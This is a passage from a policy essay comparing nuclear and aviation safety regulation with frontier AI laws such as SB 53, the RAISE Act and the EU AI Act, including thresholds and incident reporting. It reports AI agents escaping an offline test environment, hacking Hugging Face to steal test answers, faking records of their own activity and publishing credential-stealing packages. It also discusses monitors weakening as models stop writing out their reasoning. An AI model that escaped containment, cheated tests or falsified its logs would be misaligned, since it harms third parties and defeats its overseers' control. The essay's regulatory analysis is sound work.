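A regulator can check every entry in the table before an accident except the last. Suppose each of 94 American reactors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage every year, ten times the usual target. The chance that none of them would suffer core damage in a decade would still be about 39%. A regulator that judged plants by their accident records would therefore often conclude that these dangerous reactors were safe.

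Disasters are also too rare to allow a fair comparison between kinds of regulation, so the study did not recommend one kind for every industry. The choice depends on the danger, how much companies differ and what the regulator can check. For instance, requiring companies to plan for the whole danger suits an industry with varied facilities, but only if the regulator has people who can tell a good plan from a bad one.

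For frontier AI, a requirement about a single result might limit how much a model improves a novice's success at laboratory work. A regulator can measure that improvement before the model is released, but cannot yet say how much reducing it would lower the probability of an epidemic. Nuclear engineers understand much better how a hot fuel casing leads to a release of radiation.

### Whether the analogy holds for AI

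The most obvious difference between a valve and an AI model is that people will deliberately try to make the model fail. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, and a developer can run a model a million times and count the dangerous answers. But people who want a weapon will search for the one wording that works, so the model's failure rate on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how often they will succeed.

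Backups are also less independent. Suppose a developer uses two filters, each of which misses 1 dangerous request in 1,000. If they fail independently, 1 in a million gets past both. But if the second filter misses half the requests that the first one misses, 1 in 2,000 gets past both, which is 500 times as many. Two filters trained on similar data could well miss the same kinds of requests.

AI also changes faster than reactors or aircraft. The NRC was proud to have reviewed the Texas reactors in 18 months, and the FAA took about six months to write its battery conditions. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff started using it. A regulator could save time by reviewing only what had changed since the last model, but a company can present something new as a small change, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Aviation regulators also had decades of crash data to calculate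 their one-in-a-billion target, while no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the first nuclear regulators had no such record either. This is largely true. The AEC's first full study of accident probabilities appeared in 1975, 18 years after the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened. Until then, regulators relied on pessimistic assumptions and wide margins. In 1950 the AEC's safety advisers proposed a simple formula for how far the public should live from a reactor:

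distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts of heat).

A small reactor producing 10,000 kilowatts had to be one mile from people, and a modern one producing 3 million kilowatts would have to be about 17 miles away. The advisers did not have to know how likely an accident was, because they assumed a serious one could happen and kept people away from the reactor.

But early nuclear regulators had advantages that an AI regulator lacks. Doctors had studied radiation injuries for decades, instruments could measure a dose, and physicists could calculate how much radioactive material a reactor contained. The government had built most of the early reactors itself and employed many of the leading experts. Each reactor took years to build and stayed in one place, while a thief can copy a model's weights in hours. Even with these advantages, the AEC approved the reactor near Detroit against its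 advisers' warning.

Early nuclear regulation is therefore a good precedent for requiring approval before anyone can measure the probability of disaster, but it gives little reason to expect reliable estimates soon afterward. For AI, the closest equivalent to a reactor's distance from people would be isolation, such as keeping a new model on computers without an internet connection until outside experts have tested it. A regulator could check that the model was isolated without knowing how likely it was to escape.

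Isolating an AI system would be expensive, as keeping reactors far from cities was. Power companies wanted reactors near the cities that used their electricity, where 17 miles of empty land was rarely available. Regulators allowed shorter distances once companies enclosed their reactors in strong, sealed buildings built to contain radiation from a severe accident. Engineers could calculate the pressure inside such a building and test how much air leaked out. An AI developer that wanted to end the isolation early would need a safeguard that outsiders could test as convincingly, and nobody has one yet for the most dangerous capabilities.

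## What the frontier AI laws fix in advance, what they leave open and how they have aged

Legislatures have mostly fixed who must comply and what developers must report, but left open how safe a model has to be. No AI law yet requires a safeguard that outsiders can test the way engineers test a reactor building. The main texts are California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024; its successor, SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026; and the European Union's AI Act, with its Code of Practice.

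| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Rule: models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Rule: models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Rule: much the same as SB 53 | Standard: models with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
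| What they must do | Standard: take reasonable care. Rules: be able to shut the model down, hire a yearly auditor | Rules: publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 15 days. The framework's content is open | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Standards: assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep security "adequate" |
| Who gives the open terms content | Mainly courts | Each developer | Each developer, and a state office that can issue regulations | The European Commission, the code's drafters and finally the EU courts |
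| What triggers a case | For most fines, harm or an imminent threat to public safety | A breach, even without harm | A breach, even without harm | A breach, even without harm |
| How the text changes | An agency could reset the computing threshold from 2027; the rest needed a new law | A new law, after yearly recommendations | Regulations for the details, a new law for the rest | The Commission can change the threshold and its guidance; the rest needs a new law |

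All four laws use a number to define which models or developers they cover, but not to define when a model is safe enough.

### SB 1047 and the move to reasonable care

SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from weapons, and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million in damage. Early versions required developers to have "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk of such harm, and to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. In August 2024 the Assembly changed the duty to "reasonable care" and removed the perjury penalty.

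"Reasonable care" and "reasonable assurance" could lead to different results. Suppose a developer has run every test a sensible expert could suggest, but its own staff still disagree about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The developer may well have taken reasonable care, but it could hardly claim reasonable assurance. Reasonable care, the new wording, also had a long history in negligence law, which the old wording lacked.

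To help courts apply the duty, the final bill required them to consider the quality of the developer's written safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. But the August amendments limited most fines to violations that had harmed people or property or that imminently threatened public safety. The attorney general could have asked for a court order sooner, but most rulings on what the duty required would probably have come after something had gone wrong.

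Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, as quoted by R Street, a free-market think tank. He thus thought the threshold, the bill's most rule-like part, was both under- and over-inclusive. Neither objection concerned the bill's open duty of care. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but no duty of care.

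### Rules that developers write for themselves

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, in the words of a California Assembly summary. The framework must explain how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, protects its model weights and handles the risks of internal use. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, a crime the model commits largely on its own, or a loss of control. (A draft from July 2025 set the first figure at more than 100 deaths.)

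The law therefore binds each company only to its own promises. A developer that promises to run a trial with novices before every release breaks the law if it skips one, while a developer that promises only to "consider" biological risks can release a similar model without a trial.

Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, said it "does a little, not enough." ARI argued in November 2025 that nothing in the law stops a company from declaring that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. A company can drop a promise by publishing a new framework, though it must explain a material change within 30 days. ARI also pointed out that the law doesn't require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use.

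Supporters of SB 53 reply that it was designed to produce information first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench bad policies and lawmakers who wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state can check what they say and legislate later. Publication should also help a shared practice develop. If five of six developers publish a serious test for biological misuse, the sixth will have to explain to journalists and customers why it hasn't, and perhaps one day to a jury, since courts treat industry custom as evidence of what care requires.

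That pressure is real, but outsiders can more easily show that a developer broke a precise promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise vague wording. The fines should not worry a large company much, because they are capped at $1 million per violation. If a three-month delay costs a developer $50 million, paying the fine is far cheaper than keeping a promise to wait. So the law depends heavily on embarrassment, which a company can suffer both for having a thin framework and for breaking a detailed one.

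The public will see little of what developers report to California. Their incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from its public records law. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the office will publish only anonymized totals, once a year from 2027. Other developers cannot learn from these totals what went wrong in an incident or how the company involved should have prevented it.

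### New York removes a standard

The RAISE Act originally imposed a stronger duty. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. ARI presented that version as the better approach because it would have given the state some recourse against a company with poor safeguards.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, removed the open duty and copied most of SB 53. The state could instead have kept the duty and told a regulator to make it specific. The amendments also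 cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

But New York kept a rulemaking power that California lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue regulations under the act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience questioning companies about how they manage risk. The new office could add detail to requirements that developers would otherwise interpret for themselves, but it could not restore a prohibition that the legislature removed.

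### The European duties and the code

The EU AI Act comes closest to a standard whose details a regulator fills in before harm occurs. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and mitigate that risk, test their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", report serious incidents and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The act does not set a number of deaths at which a risk becomes systemic.

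The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of this. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI signed while Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the act and show in some other way that they do. Signatories assess four kinds of risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They decide beforehand what level of each risk they would accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally before release.

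European developers therefore set their own acceptable levels of risk, much as in California. But the AI Office can ask a developer to justify the level it chose. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order changes, take a model off the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

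### The enforcement record so far

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided a case under any of these laws. New York's law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, and the Commission has had its full powers for four months. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, so its record is more informative.

Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required, Fortune reported in February 2026. The framework called for protections against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research if the model posed a high cybersecurity risk, as GPT-5.3-Codex did. OpenAI replied that it had meant the requirement to apply only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording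 was "ambiguous", but said the safety report published with the model made the meaning clear.

Precedent is suited to settling this kind of dispute. A court could have told every developer whether a company may rely on what it meant by its framework or must follow what readers would take it to mean. But only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, so the Midas Project could not take the question to a judge. Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If he investigated and decided that OpenAI was right, other developers learned nothing from it.

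California acted more openly after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued, alleging that inadequate safeguards had led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

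Public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of the community, is far older than any AI statute and as open-ended as negligence. Its advantage here is that a state official can ask a court to consider the danger to everyone, while a private company can sue only over its own losses. If the case reaches a judgment, it could produce the first ruling on how a developer should contain and monitor its agents, before anyone has died. But it could also settle, as most of the FTC's data security cases did.

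Allowing enforcement before any harm occurs has not yet produced precedent. Eleven months is a short time, but cases under SB 53 depend on one office, the California Attorney General's, which has many other duties.

The federal government has made the future of the state laws less certain without displacing them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order could not itself cancel a state law. Only an act of Congress or a court ruling can do that, and Congress had passed no such act by early December 2026. A Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws, among others (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In October, Duball's *OpenAI faces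 California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that developers were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had announced.

### How computing thresholds age

Lawmakers like thresholds based on computing power because they are easy to apply and check. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the legal research group Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), points out that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for how dangerous it is. Either proxy can become less accurate while the threshold in the statute stays the same.

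The first link has weakened a lot. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls tenfold in about 27 months. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order set that number as a threshold, would have needed only about 10²⁵ by January 2026, when SB 53 took effect with the same threshold. The estimate is rough. Epoch's range of 5 to 14 months puts the tenfold fall at between 17 months and nearly four years, which is fast even at the slow end, because only a legislature can change the threshold.

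The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, by contrast, has come to cover many models that are well behind the frontier. GPT-4, released in March 2023 and then the most advanced model, was the first that Epoch believed had exceeded it. By June 2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 such models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would use the same figure for its pause.

A model can also become more capable in ways that no training threshold measures. SB 53 counts the computing power a developer uses to refine a model after its first training run, but not the computing power used to run it. A developer can therefore give a finished model better tools, let it reason for longer or run many copies together without adding to the training total. The Hugging Face incident, for example, involved about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act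 Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

LawAI also notes that public data do not confirm whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the attack was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If it was not, SB 53 did not define it as a "frontier model" or require OpenAI to report what it did, however serious. People outside the company therefore cannot tell whether the law applied.

The May 2024 version of SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This test would have kept up with better training methods, but developers would have had to predict their models' performance and choose the benchmarks for the comparison. The final bill replaced it with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have made the bill's coverage go out of date faster. If training with 10²⁶ operations cost $150 million in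 2024 and the price of computing then halved, the same training run would cost $75 million, and the bill would no longer cover the model, even though it would be just as dangerous. A regulator could have changed the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum.

The EU handles exceptions better, because the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities justify it. The threshold covers routine cases, and an open standard covers the exceptions. According to SB 53's own findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

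The $500 million revenue threshold also has a gap. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a very capable model and use it only for its own research. With little revenue, it would not count as a large developer or have to write a safety framework.

### An incident that fits the definition badly

The Hugging Face attack was also the first serious test of the incident reporting rules. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could hack, with its usual safety filters turned off and the agents cut off from the internet. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI identified its agents as the cause five days later.

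Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether OpenAI had been legally required to report this. California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Three require actual harm. A thief could copy a developer's most dangerous model, and the developer would not have to report the theft under these categories until somebody was hurt. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth category could apply. It has three conditions:

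- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents did get around OpenAI's restrictions, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- This must have happened outside a test designed to elicit that behavior. OpenAI was testing hacking, but apparently had not planned for an attack on a real company, so the condition was arguably met.
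- The incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest to satisfy, because the damage was limited and a long way from mass injury.

They concluded that the answer was unclear and arguably no. The case for reporting has since grown stronger because, according to LawAI's later article, some agents had successfully faked the records of their own activity. But people learned that by investigating, and reports are meant to prompt investigations. If a developer can't tell whether it must report until it has the results of an investigation, it may never report.

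Another problem with the third condition is that it is an open standard, and an employee of the company that would have to report is the first to apply it. If the employee decides that the risk has not materially increased, the state receives no report, and no agency or court reviews the decision. The standard could stay in force for years without anyone outside the industry interpreting it.

Lawmakers had foreseen this danger fairly well, and the poor fit came more from a political bargain than from a lack of imagination. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. That describes the Hugging Face incident much better, although lawyers could still have argued about whether it increased the risk.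 Earlier drafts of SB 53 were also broader. A California Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists a late amendment that narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

The fault in the EU's definition of a serious incident was more innocent. Its drafters wrote it for finished AI systems with a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants, and did not adapt it when they added duties for general-purpose models. An incident counts only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property seems relevant to Hugging Face, and lawyers appear to understand property here as physical objects.

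But a regulator had dealt with the problem in advance. The Commission's guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice requires signatories to report such a breach if their model directly or indirectly led to it. Neither text binds a court, but the Commission is the only enforcer and says it will follow its own interpretation. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office.

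OpenAI did not report every incident. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI reports that the company did not tell the AI Office about this and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health website. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The Commission has not said what makes a breach "serious", and the act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. It was easier to argue that the act applied to the Hugging Face attack because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released publicly on July 9, while the incident was under way.

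LawAI wants California to replace the disputed phrases with events that anyone can observe. A developer would have to report an autonomous cyberattack by a model, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, or unauthorized access to unreleased weights, even if no harm resulted. These would be good rules, and they would be easier to write now than in 2025 because the incident has shown what to include. They could still age badly if models start getting around minor controls thousands of times a year, because the state would receive thousands of trivial reports and may miss a serious one. LawAI would let the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation, but it would also make sense to let the office remove them.

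### Tests that stop working

None of the four laws prescribes a particular safety test, which looks wise after Claude Mythos Preview became too capable for many of Anthropic's tests. Monitoring methods can also become less effective. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

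Suppose a legislature in 2025 had required developers to have a second AI system read each model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Researchers would have thought this sensible, since many models then did much of their hard thinking in writing. By late 2026 a developer could comply fully yet learn less from the check with each new model. Worse, a clean result might reassure people who did not know that the model had stopped writing down the relevant reasoning.

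The EU's phrase "reflecting the state of the art" avoids this because what it requires changes as methods improve. It is less useful if methods fall behind the models they test. A developer that uses the best monitoring available has arguably met the standard, even if that monitoring would miss most deception. The regulator then needs to ask whether anyone should release a model that nobody can check properly. The EU act gives the Commission the power to ask that, but under SB 53 a developer whose monitoring no longer works can rewrite its framework, explain the change and carry on.

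### How quickly the laws can change

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly. The final law instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them. No official can adjust the law's main definitions when something new appears, whereas the FAA can set special conditions for an aircraft with new features.

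California's response to the Hugging Face incident gives a fair idea of how long it takes to revise the rules. On September 18, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers losses of control (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, among them a "kill switch" for dangerous models (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The recommendations came out on November 18. On December 1, Newsom promised another order to prepare agencies for bills that four lawmakers had drafted but the legislature had not passed, according to Wolffe (*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, 2026).

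More than four months after the incident, the definition had not changed. Ordinary California bills take effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, almost eighteen months after the attack. A two-thirds vote or a special session could bring that date forward. The choice will probably fall to the next governor, Xavier Becerra, who has said he wants to move quickly.

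The state did pass two related laws in the meantime. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems to register with the state and meet independence standards, but it does not require developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of approved organizations that assess AI models, and the state must publish its approval criteria by May 1, 2027. Moses notes that such an assessment will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability in a later lawsuit. If the organizations publish their methods, courts may be able to compare a developer's conduct with something firmer than the developer's own framework.

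The European Commission can revise its guidelines without a vote in Parliament, and it plans to review the code at least every two years. It can also change the computing threshold, but this takes longer because Parliament and the member states have three months to object, which they can extend to six. The Commission kept the threshold at 10²⁵ in its guidelines of July 2025, when more than 30 models had already passed it. It can also clarify, without new legislation, what makes a cybersecurity breach serious and whether near misses count, and LawAI has asked it to do both.

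New York has already rewritten its law, removing the open-ended duty before the law took effect. The state's new office will be able to add detail by regulation after public comment, which should be quicker than passing a statute but would still take months.

California's November recommendations would go much further than a better definition. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. SB 53 relies on companies' own promises, whereas under these proposals a regulator would decide what is good enough. Someone would still have to write the baseline standards and keep them current, which is the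 hardest part.
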